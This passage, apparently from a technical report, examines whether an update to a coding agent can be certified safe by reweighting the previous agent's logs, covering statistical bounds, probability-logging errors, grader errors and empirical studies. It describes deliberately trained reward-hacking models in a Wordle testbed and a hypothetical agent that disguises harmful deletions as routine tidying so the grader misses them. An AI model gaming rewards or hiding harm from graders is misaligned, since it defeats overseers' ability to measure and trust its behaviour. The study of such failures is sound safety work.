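*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) derives a lower bound for the self-normalised estimator. The method repeatedly simulates new actions from the old policy in the logged situations to see how much the weights could have varied. The company could apply such a bound to harmless outcomes, but the term for chance variation in the tasks, √(*x*/2*n*) with *x* ≈ 3.7 at 95% confidence, would alone require about 184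 million logs. The proof also covers only single decisions in which exactly one action earns a reward, whereas a coding task usually has many harmless solutions.

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) avoids importance weights by assuming that the expected outcome of each action belongs to a known class of functions. This assumption would be hard to verify for a coding agent.

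Betting methods give some of the tightest bounds. A hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the candidate's harm rate is at least *r*. The gambler wins a little money on each harmless log and loses an amount that depends on the log's weight on each harmful one. If the claim is true, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the gambler does reach £20, the company can reject the claim at 95% confidence.

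The gambler must never be able to lose more than she has, so the largest possible weight limits her stake. At the highest permitted stake, each harmless log multiplies her money by *M*/(*M* − *r*), and she reaches £20 after about 3*M*/*r* harmless logs. This matches the 3*M*/*n* rule, but the company may now check the result after every log and stop as soon as it is good enough. An ordinary confidence bound does not allow this, because each extra check adds another chance to be wrong.

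The gambler can instead bet that the safe mass is high. A large weight on a harmless log then only adds to her winnings, so she doesn't need to know the maximum weight. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) used this kind of bet to build bounds that hold at every sample size, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended them to old policies that change over time. They give the example of a trial in which most patients have a 1-in-5 chance of receiving a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a 1-in-1,000 chance. Most of the weights are 5 and the largest is 1,000, so a bound based on the largest would be needlessly wide.

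Wang studies how far betting methods can be improved. For any set of logs, a valid certificate of improvement requires a minimum expected number of episodes, whatever the estimator. The best betting strategy bets on the weighted outcomes and also places fair bets on the old agent's actions, at the odds its own probabilities imply. These extra bets cancel some of the noise from the average weight. In small simulated tasks, Wang's certifier typically needed 1.13 to 1.64 times the minimum number of episodes. Older capped bounds needed 9 to 52 times more episodes, or failed.

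Better methods could therefore make some of the figures in the table much smaller. But that certifier lists every possible episode, which is infeasible for text. A version for larger problems can use limits on the ratio at each step, but the company would again have to prove those limits.

### Choosing after looking at the logs

All these guarantees assume that the company tests one candidate, using rules it set before seeing the results. Suppose it trains 20 versions of the agent whose true harm rates are all slightly above the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. On average one will pass, and the company will release it. Thomas and colleagues similarly note that testing two policies, each on all the data, can double the error rate.

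The company can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each candidate. With *K* candidates, it replaces ln(2/δ) in the margins with ln(2*K*/δ). The safe-mass method then needs about 19% more logs for two candidates and about 2.2 times as many for 100.

The company can also split the logs, using one part to choose a candidate and the other to certify it. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data for choosing and the rest for a single test. This raises the total data needed by 25% regardless of the number of candidates, so with three or more candidates, splitting takes less data than the correction. In simulations, Bourigault and Bourigault confirmed that certificates fail when a company uses the same logs for both steps, and that splitting them makes a good candidate less likely to pass.

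Choosing the cap creates the same problem. Any cap that the company fixes in advance gives a valid safe-mass bound, but trying fifty caps and reporting the lowest bound does not. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* uses a twentieth of the logs to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* sets the cap at the fifth-largest observed weight, though a footnote says that the theory requires choosing it before seeing the data. The company should also fix its severity threshold and the dates of its logs beforehand, since changing either afterwards could turn a failure into a pass.

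Testing repeatedly on the same held-out logs raises the chance of a false certificate. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the total error over *k* rounds of testing was at most 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to *k*δ. If the company tests a new candidate every month on the same logs at 95% confidence, its chance of at least one false certificate in a year could reach 60%. Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests would keep that chance to at most 5%, but the safe-mass method would then need about 1.7 times as many logs. This works only if the developers learn nothing from each test except whether the candidate passed. If they studied the held-out failures and trained the next candidate to avoid them, they would need new logs to test it.

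The 3*M*/*n* rule for clean logs is an exception. It uses only the predecessor's record and a proven maximum weight, so the same logs can certify every candidate whose weights never exceed that maximum, including one trained on those logs.

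## Are the recorded probabilities and harm labels accurate enough?

The bounds above treat the weights and labels as exact, but both are measured and can contain errors. A long run's weight is a product of thousands of probability ratios, so small errors in them can compound. A wrong label shifts the estimate in proportion to the weight of its log.

### Recorded and recomputed probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then draws a token at random and can store its probability. If the engine didn't store the probability, the company can recompute it later by feeding the finished text back through the model.

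The company has to compute the candidate's probabilities itself, because the candidate didn't write the logs. For the predecessor, the recorded probabilities are better than recomputed ones, because the weights must correct for the distribution that produced each token. The company can also test the probabilities by recomputing the predecessor's and dividing them by the recorded ones, which should give every log a weight of 1.

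The numbers a model outputs while generating text often differ from those it outputs when the same text is fed back through it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for text generated with vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. In vLLM's default mode, they were identical to the last bit at only 53 of 384 positions for one model and 5 of 384 for another.

Because of rounding, a model can give the same token in the same context different probabilities on different runs. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰, then subtracts 10²⁰, and gets 0 instead of 0.1. Subtracting first would give 0.1, so the order of operations affects the result. An inference engine processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, so a token's probability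 can depend on how busy the server was. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) also affect a model's responses.

### How small errors add up

Most of these errors are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared vLLM with training software running the same model weights. Token log-probabilities differed only slightly on average, but the largest differences were close to 1 nat, enough to change a probability by a factor of 2.7. In one example with a larger model, vLLM generated "The problem states that", while the training software gave a colon a higher probability than "that" after "states".

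The errors are larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. Rounding can change which sub-networks the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same mixture-of-experts model on two engines and found that the engines used different sub-networks in at least one layer at 92% of the positions checked. They also measured the differences between the engines' log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), over about 12 million tokens. The standard deviation was 0.29, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary model, and the largest difference was 19.4, compared with 2.1. A shift in log-odds hardly changes the probability of a token that is almost certain, so the effect on the weights comes mainly from the less certain tokens.

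Suppose the two agents are identical, so that every weight should be 1, but each token's log-probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. Over 10,000 tokens, the log weight has a standard deviation of

0.02 × √10,000 = 2

If the log weights follow a bell curve, the effective sample size falls to exp(−2²), or about 1.8% of the logs.

| Error per token | Spread of the log weight over 10,000 tokens | Effective sample size of a million logs |
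|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 0.1 | 990,000 |
| 0.005 nats | 0.5 | 780,000 |
| 0.01 nats | 1 | 370,000 |
| 0.02 nats | 2 | 18,000 |
| 0.03 nats | 3 | 120 |

An error of 0.02 nats per token would therefore put the company below its target of 30,000 even if the update had changed nothing. The problem is much worse for Yu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model. Nearly a quarter of its tokens had a probability below one half, and the log-probabilities of those tokens typically differed between the engines by about 0.12 nats. If those errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, they alone give a spread of about 8 over 10,000 tokens, which would leave almost no usable information.

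Real errors also tend to go in one direction, which makes them more harmful than independent errors. A token drawn by one engine is, on average, more probable in that engine than in any other. Li and colleagues measured this error with an engine that stored the model's numbers in 8 bits to save memory. It was about 0.02 nats per token and added up to 8.9 nats over long responses, enough to make a weight wrong by a factor of about 7,000. Dividing by the total weight would cancel an error that was the same in every log, but this error grows with length. At 0.02 nats per token, the weight of a 500-token run would be too high or too low by a factor of 7.4 relative to that of a 400-token run.

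Li and colleagues found an error below 0.001 nats per token with the more usual 16-bit numbers. Thinking Machines Lab reports a KL divergence of about 0.001 between its own engine and training software. If that figure is per token, the earlier table implies that the company would need at least 22,000 logs of 10,000-token runs to overcome the software difference alone.

### When the sampling settings distort the record

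A recorded probability can also be wrong. Many engines use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 95%, and discards the rest. If the kept tokens add up to 96%, a token with an original probability of 48% is drawn 50% of the time. An engine that records 48% understates the true probability by 4% of its value. A hundred such tokens would make the run's weight about 59 times too large.

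In 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues reported that the version of vLLM they used couldn't return the adjusted probabilities. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software and published training recipes. Of the 55 that disclosed their sampling settings, seven left a mismatch of this kind uncorrected. A company that kept its logs only for debugging has probably checked its recorded probabilities less carefully than these projects did.

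Recording the adjusted probabilities doesn't restore the discarded tokens. If the candidate gave 0.1% of its probability, on average, to tokens that the predecessor's settings ruled out, about 63% of its 1,000-token runs would contain at least one such token. The predecessor's logs could not include any of those runs, and the average weight would fall to about 0.37.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes one remedy for training, which is again to restrict the new model, this time to the tokens that the old one kept. For certification, this would give the harm rate of a restricted candidate that the company doesn't plan to release. The paper's experiments instead ran with top-p sampling turned off. The company could also turn it off when recording future logs, if its engineers can tolerate an occasional odd token.

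Some companies run their agents at temperature zero, which makes the engine always choose the most likely token. In theory, the predecessor then has only one possible response to each prompt. The logs contain no information about what would happen if the candidate chose even one different token.

In practice, batching still adds some randomness, but the engine can't record its probability. Thinking Machines Lab requested the same text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different versions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The model's own probabilities for those words don't show the 0.8% chance of the second wording, because that chance depended on the server's load.

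### Missing tokens, reasoning and instructions

Recomputing a probability requires the exact tokens that the model read and wrote. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that a model might write "HAVING" as H and AVING, while software that splits the stored text again produces HAV and ING. The two sequences have different probabilities. Most agent software passes text, not tokens, between the model and its tools, so the original split is easily lost. vLLM can now return the token IDs with each response.

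The surrounding text can change too. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes software that reads a model's tool call, stores it as data and later writes it out again with extra spaces. The standard formatting for some models also deletes earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives, and some agent software sends terminal output as user messages, which can trigger this deletion. If the company rebuilds a conversation with different formatting rules, it may restore reasoning that the agent could no longer see, or remove reasoning that the agent could still see. The safest record is the exact sequence of tokens sent to the model at each call.

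The probability of an action is harder to recover if the predecessor's reasoning was never stored. Suppose the predecessor concludes in 2% of runs that a folder contains only duplicates, deletes the folder in 99% of those runs, and never deletes it otherwise. The true probability of deletion is 1.98%, averaged over all the reasoning the agent might have produced. Feeding the task and the deletion back to the model without any reasoning could give a figure far from 1.98%, because the model never had to choose an action without reasoning first. A company that rents its model from another developer may not have access to the reasoning or the probabilities.

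The agent's standing instructions, or system prompt, are also part of its policy. If the company changed them in October, it must score the predecessor's September logs with the September version and the candidate with the version it plans to release. Using the old instructions for both would estimate the candidate's harm rate under instructions the company doesn't plan to release it with.

### What exact probabilities cost

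The usual fix is to rewrite the engine's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of its texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the kernels increased the time to generate 1,000 short responses from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some tuning.

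The slowdown can be greater on large models. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the kernels raised the time per generation step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Keeping most of the ordinary kernels and padding every batch to the same size reduced this to 32.6 milliseconds. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed reproducible output, and found that total speed fell by 56%. The company should therefore put requests that need reproducible output on separate servers.

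An engine can give consistent results and still differ from the software used for scoring. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports an exact match between vLLM and a training program for one small model, but training took 2.4 times as long. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports kernels that also give identical results when the number of GPUs changes.

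A "deterministic" setting may also fail on a particular model. Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's setting matched perfectly for one model, but for another it matched at only 5 or 192 of 384 positions, depending on the kernels. Their own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs on a single GPU, doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models and is slower than the standard engines' default modes.

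The company can avoid part of this problem by recording the adjusted probability of each token as the predecessor works. The denominator of each weight is then correct regardless of server load. The numerator is computed by running the candidate in the scoring software, which may round differently from the production engine. That difference probably has little effect on how often the candidate causes harm, but it makes the weights noisier. Matching the two engines exactly would therefore mainly increase the effective sample size.

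If the old logs contain no probabilities, the company can recompute them for both models with the same software. Much of the rounding error may then cancel, especially if the update is small. But the estimate is reliable only if the remaining error is unrelated to harm, which the company would have to assume.

### When one label changes the answer

Label errors can badly distort the estimate even when runs are short. Suppose the grader marks one harmless log as harmful, and that log has a weight of 500. Across the company's million logs, this false alarm adds 500 per million to the estimated harm rate, which is five times the company's limit of 1 in 10,000. In a direct test of 30,000 runs, one false alarm would add only about 33 per million.

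Missed harms lower the estimate. In the earlier example of leaked passwords, the logs contain about three leaks, each with a weight of 100. If the grader misses one, the estimate falls from 300 per million to 200, and if it misses all three, the estimate is zero. A direct test of 30,000 runs would contain about nine leaks, so missing one would lower the estimate by only a ninth.

Let *m* be the share of the candidate's harmful runs that the grader would miss, and *f* the share of its harmless runs that the grader would flag. With correct weights, the estimate averages

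*H*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *H*)*f*

where *H* is the candidate's true harm rate. If *H* is 1 in 10,000, *m* is 10% and *f* is 1 in 1,000, the result is about 109 per 100,000, almost 11 times the true rate. Even a grader that is right about 99.9% of harmless runs would mostly be measuring its own false alarms.

Experts can remove the grader's false alarms by checking every flagged log. If the grader flags 1 in 1,000 of the predecessor's harmless runs, a million logs contain about 1,000 false alarms and a few hundred real harms. Checking all of these at ten minutes each would take roughly 220 hours.

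### Finding the harms that the grader missed

Missed harms are harder to find because they are hidden among almost a million logs that the grader passed. The company can estimate their effect by having experts label a random sample of logs. If log *i* has a known probability *πᵢ* of being in that sample, the corrected estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *wᵢgᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*wᵢ*/*πᵢ*)(*eᵢ* − *gᵢ*)

Here *gᵢ* is the grader's label and *eᵢ* is the expert's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The first sum covers all *n* logs, and the second covers only those the experts labelled. Each expert-labelled log counts as 1/*πᵢ* logs, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If the experts are right, the correction removes the grader's bias, however poor the grader is. Causal Judge Evaluation similarly uses a small expert-labelled sample to correct cheap grades.

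The correction is very noisy for rare harms. Suppose experts check 1,000 of the million logs, chosen with equal probability. Finding one missed harm with a weight of 1 would add 1,000 per million to the estimate, ten times the limit. If all the weights were 1 and the experts found no missed harms, they could conclude only that the rate of missed harms is below about 3,000 per million.

It is better to choose logs in proportion to their weights, so that experts concentrate on the logs that could change the answer most. When the weights average 1, each check is then roughly as informative as checking one of the candidate's own runs. Ruling out a missed-harm rate above 1 in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 checks that find no missed harm, as many as a direct test, but the candidate would never have to act.

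The company could check far fewer logs if it knew how often the grader catches real harms. Suppose it tests the grader on 100 runs that experts know to be harmful, and the grader catches 90. At 97.5% confidence, the true catch rate is at least 82%. The company can use the remaining 2.5% of its permitted 5% error to calculate an upper bound on the harm that the grader catches, then divide that bound by 0.82, which raises it by about a fifth. This method works only if the 100 test runs resemble the harms that the candidate would cause.

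### Why the same grader may do worse on the candidate

The share of harms a grader catches depends on the mix of harms, which can change between agents. Suppose the predecessor's logs contain 100 harmful deletions. In 90 of them the agent plainly states what it is deleting, and in the other ten it describes the deletion as routine tidying. If the grader catches only the plainly stated deletions, it misses 10% of the harmful deletions.

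Suppose the candidate makes plain deletions a tenth as often as its predecessor and disguised ones ten times as often. Its true harm rate is 9 + 100 = 109 per million, just above the company's limit. The weighted estimate is 9 per million, because the grader misses the disguised deletions, which are now 92% of the harm. Correcting for the old miss rate of 10% would raise the estimate only to 10 per million.

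Training can cause this kind of shift. If developers use the same grader to penalise harmful behaviour, the candidate learns to avoid the harms the grader catches but is not penalised for those the grader misses. The company should therefore certify the candidate with a grader that played no part in its training. Expert checks alone might not reveal the problem. Even if experts checked 1,000 logs, sampled in proportion to the candidate's weights, they would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten disguised deletions.

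## What happens when old logs are reweighted for language models?

Researchers have tried reweighting old logs for language models several times since 2025. It has worked when runs were short and the new model was close to the old one. Otherwise it has mostly failed, sometimes even when the usual diagnostic looked reassuring. These tests estimated average scores rather than rare harms, which is easier because every log carries some information about an average.

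### A word game with exact probabilities

The cleanest test avoids the measurement errors described above. Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, trained a language model with half a billion parameters to play Wordle, where the player has six guesses at a secret word and learns after each one which letters are right. The model could choose from only 156 words, so Roussel could compute the exact probability of every guess.

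The logging model, standing in for the predecessor, produced 2,000 games. It guessed at random on 15% of its turns, which guaranteed overlap by giving every word a probability of at least 0.15/156, or about 0.001. Roussel then built several candidates, estimated their scores from the 2,000 games, and had them play to measure their real scores.

The estimated score was a deliberately flawed training reward, or proxy, which gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. A separate "truth" score rewarded solving the game in few guesses. Roussel called a candidate a reward hacker if its proxy score was higher than the starting model's and its truth score was lower. Seven attempts to produce a hacker by ordinary reinforcement learning failed, so Roussel trained the hackers to copy a scripted player that exploited the flaw.

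| Candidate | Effective sample size (share of logs) | Largest weight | Real proxy score | Weighted estimate | Error | Choices at the exploration floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | 0.64 | 7 | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397 | about 0.01 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed reward, but no hacker | 0.48 | 29 | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.014 | 2% |
| Degraded | 0.12 | 42 | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.010 | 12% |
| Benign improver | 0.03 | 169 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.000 | 1% |
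| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 2,041 | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.122 | 16% |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 64 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.017 | 15% |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 223 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.000 | 15% |
| Retracted hacker | 0.00 | 15 | 0.563 | 0.504 | 0.059 | 12% |

The estimates are self-normalised. Roussel had decided in advance to trust them only if the effective sample size was at least 0.05, or 100 games. All three candidates that passed had errors of about 0.01, no larger than the variation in the drift model's real score between live tests. Reweighting the logs also correctly put the degraded candidate below the logging model, at 0.365 against 0.396, so Roussel could have rejected it without letting it play.

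Below the threshold, some estimates were still excellent and one was badly wrong. Without the live games, Roussel could not have known which estimates to trust. Even the excellent ones are little help in assessing rare harms. An effective sample size of 0.00 means fewer than ten games, which can be enough to estimate an average score. But if a harm occurs once in 10,000 runs, ten games would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

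Roussel used only one small model, one random seed for the estimates and games of at most six guesses, and every hacker exploited the same flaw. Few companies would let a coding agent take 15% of its actions at random. Even with that much exploration, one guess can have a ratio of about 1,040, so a six-guess game could in theory have a weight of about 10¹⁸. That would make a certificate that depends on a maximum weight useless even for games this short.

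### Distance from the old agent is not harm

Roussel first hypothesised that a low effective sample size would distinguish hackers from benign models and also expose bad ones. Two candidates disproved this. The benign improver fell below the threshold even though its truth score was about twice the logging model's, and the degraded candidate passed even though its truth score had dropped from 0.253 to 0.172.

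The formula contains no harm labels, so a low value means only that the new agent behaves differently, whether better or worse. A company that treated a low value as a safety warning would hold back a much safer agent and might approve one that had subtly deteriorated.

Roussel's second measure, shown in the last column, is the share of a candidate's choices that the logging model would have made only through random exploration. The improver almost never made such choices, though it picked words with very different frequencies from the logging model's. The hackers made such choices about 15% of the time. The hacker that solved more games took 5.35 guesses per game on average, so about 58% of its games would contain at least one such choice if the choices were independent. The logs contain very few games like that.

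More logs may help a company if the new agent does familiar things at new frequencies, but more logs of the same kind help very little if it does things the old agent almost never did. Roussel suggests using the second measure to decide which candidates to test live first, and doesn't present it as a hacking detector. A hacking model could use only familiar words, and a benign one could favour unusual words, though Roussel built neither kind of model.

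The retracted candidate is a further reason for caution, because it set off both warnings with no measurable loss in truth score. Its effective sample size was 0.00, and it made 12% of its choices at the exploration floor, the same share as the degraded model. It first passed the hacking test because its truth score was 0.051 below the starting model's. Roussel then discovered that the models had faced different secret words, because one random-number generator had picked both the secrets and the guesses. When Roussel retrained the model twice with the same recipe and tested the copies on matched words, the differences were −0.002 and +0.002. Roussel withdrew the certification as a product of noise and selection.

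Roussel also compared a hacker with a benign model that was equally far from the logging model, to separate hacking from distance. Roussel took the hacker that solved more games and adjusted the drift model's sampling temperature until the two had similar weight variance. The adjusted drift model was clearly benign, since it played better than the logging model. Roussel then divided the logs into 20 parts and calculated six diagnostics on each. To pass, a diagnostic had to follow the gap between proxy and truth clearly more closely than it followed the weight variance. None passed, though the effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 where the rule required 0.50. Even that result is doubtful, because Roussel had to estimate the gap with the same unreliable weights.

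### The average weight gives a clearer warning

A simple calculation from the table shows what had gone wrong with two of the candidates. The effective sample size, as a share of the logs, is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. The average squared weight can't exceed the largest weight times the average weight. It follows that

Average weight ≤ largest weight × effective sample size (as a share of the logs)

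A reported share of 0.00 means less than 0.005. The hacker that solved more games had a largest weight of 64, so its average weight was below 64 × 0.005 = 0.32. The retracted candidate's average weight was below 0.08. Both averages should have been close to 1, so the logs lacked most of what these models do.

This did not show in the self-normalised estimates of 0.507 and 0.504. An unnormalised, per-decision estimate gave 0.194 and 0.113, far below the real scores of 0.524 and 0.563. A company should therefore report the raw average weight alongside the effective sample size. The largest weight can't replace the raw average, because it can be small when the logs lack the games that would have had large weights. The retracted candidate's largest weight was only 15 for this reason.

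### A high effective sample size can be empty

In the Wordle test, estimates with a high effective sample size were accurate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* shows that estimates can be inaccurate despite a high effective sample size once the weights have been adjusted.

The study used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous language models. The logging model was Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The four candidates were a clone with the same model and instructions but a different random seed, the same model with changed instructions, a model with 405 billion parameters, and a deliberately unhelpful model. A cheap model scored every response, and GPT-5's scores were treated as correct. These scores measured answer quality, so the study doesn't test how well the method estimates harm.

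| Candidate | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Coverage | Penalty on the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 times |
| Changed instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 times |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 times |
| Unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 times |

The main task was to say which of two models gave better answers. Guessing would be right half the time. Estimates from the raw weights were right for 38% of pairs, and estimates from stabilised weights for 47%. Estimates were right for 94% of pairs when the candidates wrote fresh responses and the cheap model scored them, with a correction based on a sample of GPT-5 scores. These are averages over 1,250 runs of each method, with different numbers of prompts and GPT-5 labels.

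Stabilisation replaces each raw weight with one that depends on the lightweight model's score for that response. The procedure fits one set of weights that rises with the score and another that falls, and it can add a third in which every weight is 1. It then mixes the sets in the proportions that give the lowest estimated variance. Two responses with the same score get the same weight, even if the candidate is a million times more likely to write one than the other. This makes the weights much more even but discards most of the information about how the candidate differs from the logging model.

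In the extreme case, giving every log a weight of 1 raises the effective sample size to 100%, but the estimate is then the old agent's score rather than the new agent's.

Something similar may have happened in the study. With the unhelpful model excluded, the stabilised estimates had a typical error of about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which matched the estimates from fresh responses, but the stabilised estimates couldn't rank the models. The error was probably small because the other candidates were about as good as the logging model, so an estimate near the logging model's score was never far wrong. The equivalent mistake in certification would be to report the old agent's harm rate as the new one's.

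The nominal 95% confidence intervals from stabilised weights contained the true score about 99% of the time. But they were so wide that they did ten times worse than the intervals from fresh responses on a measure that penalises both width and misses.

### The coverage bound and its threshold

*Causal Judge Evaluation* explains the failure with a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate from reweighted logs. It starts from a region of responses that are typical of the candidate. Let α be the share of the candidate's responses in that region, and β the share of the logged responses in it. With *n* logs,

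Standard error ≥ [σα / √(β*n*)] × √(1 + χ²)

Here σ is the smallest amount of noise left in the score for a fixed prompt and response, and χ² is the variance of the weights inside the region after rescaling them to average 1. The first factor arises because only β*n* logs fall in the region, which makes the noise in their average at least σ/√(β*n*), and because the region accounts for a share α of the candidate's behaviour. The second factor is the usual increase in noise from unequal weights.

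In practice, the study defined the region by surprise:

1. For each of the candidate's own responses, calculate how improbable its tokens are on average, according to the candidate.
2. Set a limit that 90% of these responses meet, so that α is 0.9.
3. Find the share of logged responses that also meet the limit. This is β, the coverage column in the table.

The study advises against relying on old logs when coverage is below 0.70, and only the clone met that threshold. The threshold is a rule of thumb for about 5,000 responses and a difference in quality of about 0.02.

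Low coverage seems to explain only part of the failure. For the larger model, the coverage factor is 0.9/√0.19, or about 2.1, while the reported penalty is 23.8. If the penalty is the product of this factor and one for uneven weights inside the region, most of it comes from the uneven weights. Coverage alone is a poor guide to how imprecise an estimate will be. The model with changed instructions had 49% coverage, against 19% for the larger model, but its penalty was more than twice as large.

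The threshold also doesn't transfer to harm certificates. If a grader always gives the same trajectory the same label, no noise remains once the trajectory is fixed, so σ and the lower limit are both zero, however bad the overlap. The region also leaves out a tenth of the candidate's behaviour, so a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000 could lie entirely outside it, and a company could pass the coverage test with no logs of that harm.

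The clone's result is the most worrying in the table. The clone was the same model with the same instructions, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%. The raw figure was 26%, because probabilities recomputed through a hosting service contained numerical errors. At that rate, a million logs would be equivalent to about 262,000 fresh runs, even with no change to the model. When only the instructions changed, the equivalent fell to about 6,000 fresh runs, well below the company's target of 30,000.

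The study's results don't show how much of the failure came from these errors and how much from poor overlap. A company that recorded its probabilities carefully could do better. But the probabilities for the Wordle improver were exact, and reweighting still cut the effective sample size by 97% in about five guesses.

### How quickly training uses up old logs

Neither study shows how far a model moves during ordinary training. Reinforcement learning on text from a slightly older version of the model provides some evidence, because it involves the same problem the company faces, but with a gap of minutes between versions instead of months.

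Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on Countdown, a number puzzle. At each step it learned from 512 responses, all written by the version from before training. The effective sample size fell below 50% after 11 steps, or 5,632 responses. By then the old and new versions differed by about 0.15 nats per token on the old version's text. If the changes in the tokens' log probabilities had followed a bell curve with that average, the effective sample size would have been about 74%, so a few tokens must have changed far more than the rest.

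The figure of one half is for a single token, and the loss compounds over longer sequences. If the squared ratio averaged 2 at every token, a million logs would be worth about 31,000 fresh runs after five tokens and about 30 after fifteen. Real losses would probably be less regular, because training can change a few tokens a lot and leave the rest alone. In one setting with a smaller model, 1% of the tokens accounted for 78% of the total change at step 5, but only 11% at step 40. The speed of change also depends on the model and the learning rate. On the smaller model, the shift under the same importance-weighted training stayed below 0.3 nats per token for all 40 steps.

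In training, the effective sample size did work as a warning. The reweighted model began to depart from models trained on fresh text at the step where the effective sample size fell below one half. By step 30 the gap was 152 times the normal difference between two models trained on fresh text. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that learned mathematics from text up to ten updates old. The effective sample size, measured over whole responses, collapsed before the model's accuracy did.

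A low effective sample size means something different in training than in a release decision. In training, it is a rough sign that the next update will be noisy. Huang and colleagues respond by making the update smaller, and Li and colleagues by switching to text from the current model. A company deciding on a release can't make the decision smaller, and the direct equivalent of switching to current text would be to run the candidate.

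### Longer runs

Agents make many more decisions than a Wordle player. The benign drift model had an effective sample size of 0.64 per log over about five guesses. If further decisions reduced it at the same rate, the effective sample size of a million logs would fall below the company's target after about 39 decisions. For the benign improver, that would happen after about five.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* compares its own simulator with the standard estimators on longer tasks. The four sets of tasks were answering questions by searching, doing science experiments in a text game, doing household chores in another text game, and shopping on a simulated website. For each candidate, the team created five versions that took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, then used the estimators to rank the five by performance. A rank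 correlation of 1 means the order is perfect, and −1 means it is exactly reversed.

| Task | Logged runs | Average steps per run | Ordinary estimate, rank correlation | Self-normalised estimate, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 512 | 6.4 | −0.90 | +0.90 |
| Science experiments | 512 | 9.1 | +0.21 | +0.97 |
| Household chores | 256 | 29.5 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Online shopping | 640 | 14.4 | −0.90 | +0.90 |

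Across all six comparisons in the study, including two not shown here, the ordinary estimate had an average correlation of −0.61, so it tended to rank the worst versions highest. The study attributes this to weights that spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. A likely reason for the reversed order is that a version that sometimes acts at random gives every permitted action a reasonable probability. The logged actions then get larger weights, so the estimate rises as the agent gets worse.

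The self-normalised results look much better, but their positive rank correlations are spurious, according to the study, and a company that looked only at those correlations would have been badly misled. Over long runs, a single log had nearly all the weight, and the apparent successes came from ties created when the computer rounded tiny numbers to zero.

This test was harsher than a routine update would be. The candidates for household chores and shopping were specialised models, but the logs used to evaluate them came wholly or partly from a general-purpose model. The old agents also ran at temperature zero, while the weights used the models' ordinary probabilities. The logs therefore didn't follow the distribution in the weights' denominator, which breaks a basic condition of the method. The failure is good evidence about applying the formula to logs as they often exist, but weaker evidence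 about applying it to carefully recorded ones.

The problem can remain even when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours the model chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the team can calculate the exact probability of each choice. The model had learned to imitate doctors before a second program began to choose among its suggestions. Even so, the team warns that weights multiplied over a patient's whole stay can become concentrated on a few trajectories. The team also had to estimate the doctors' probabilities, because the true ones are unknown.

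### What this means for successive releases

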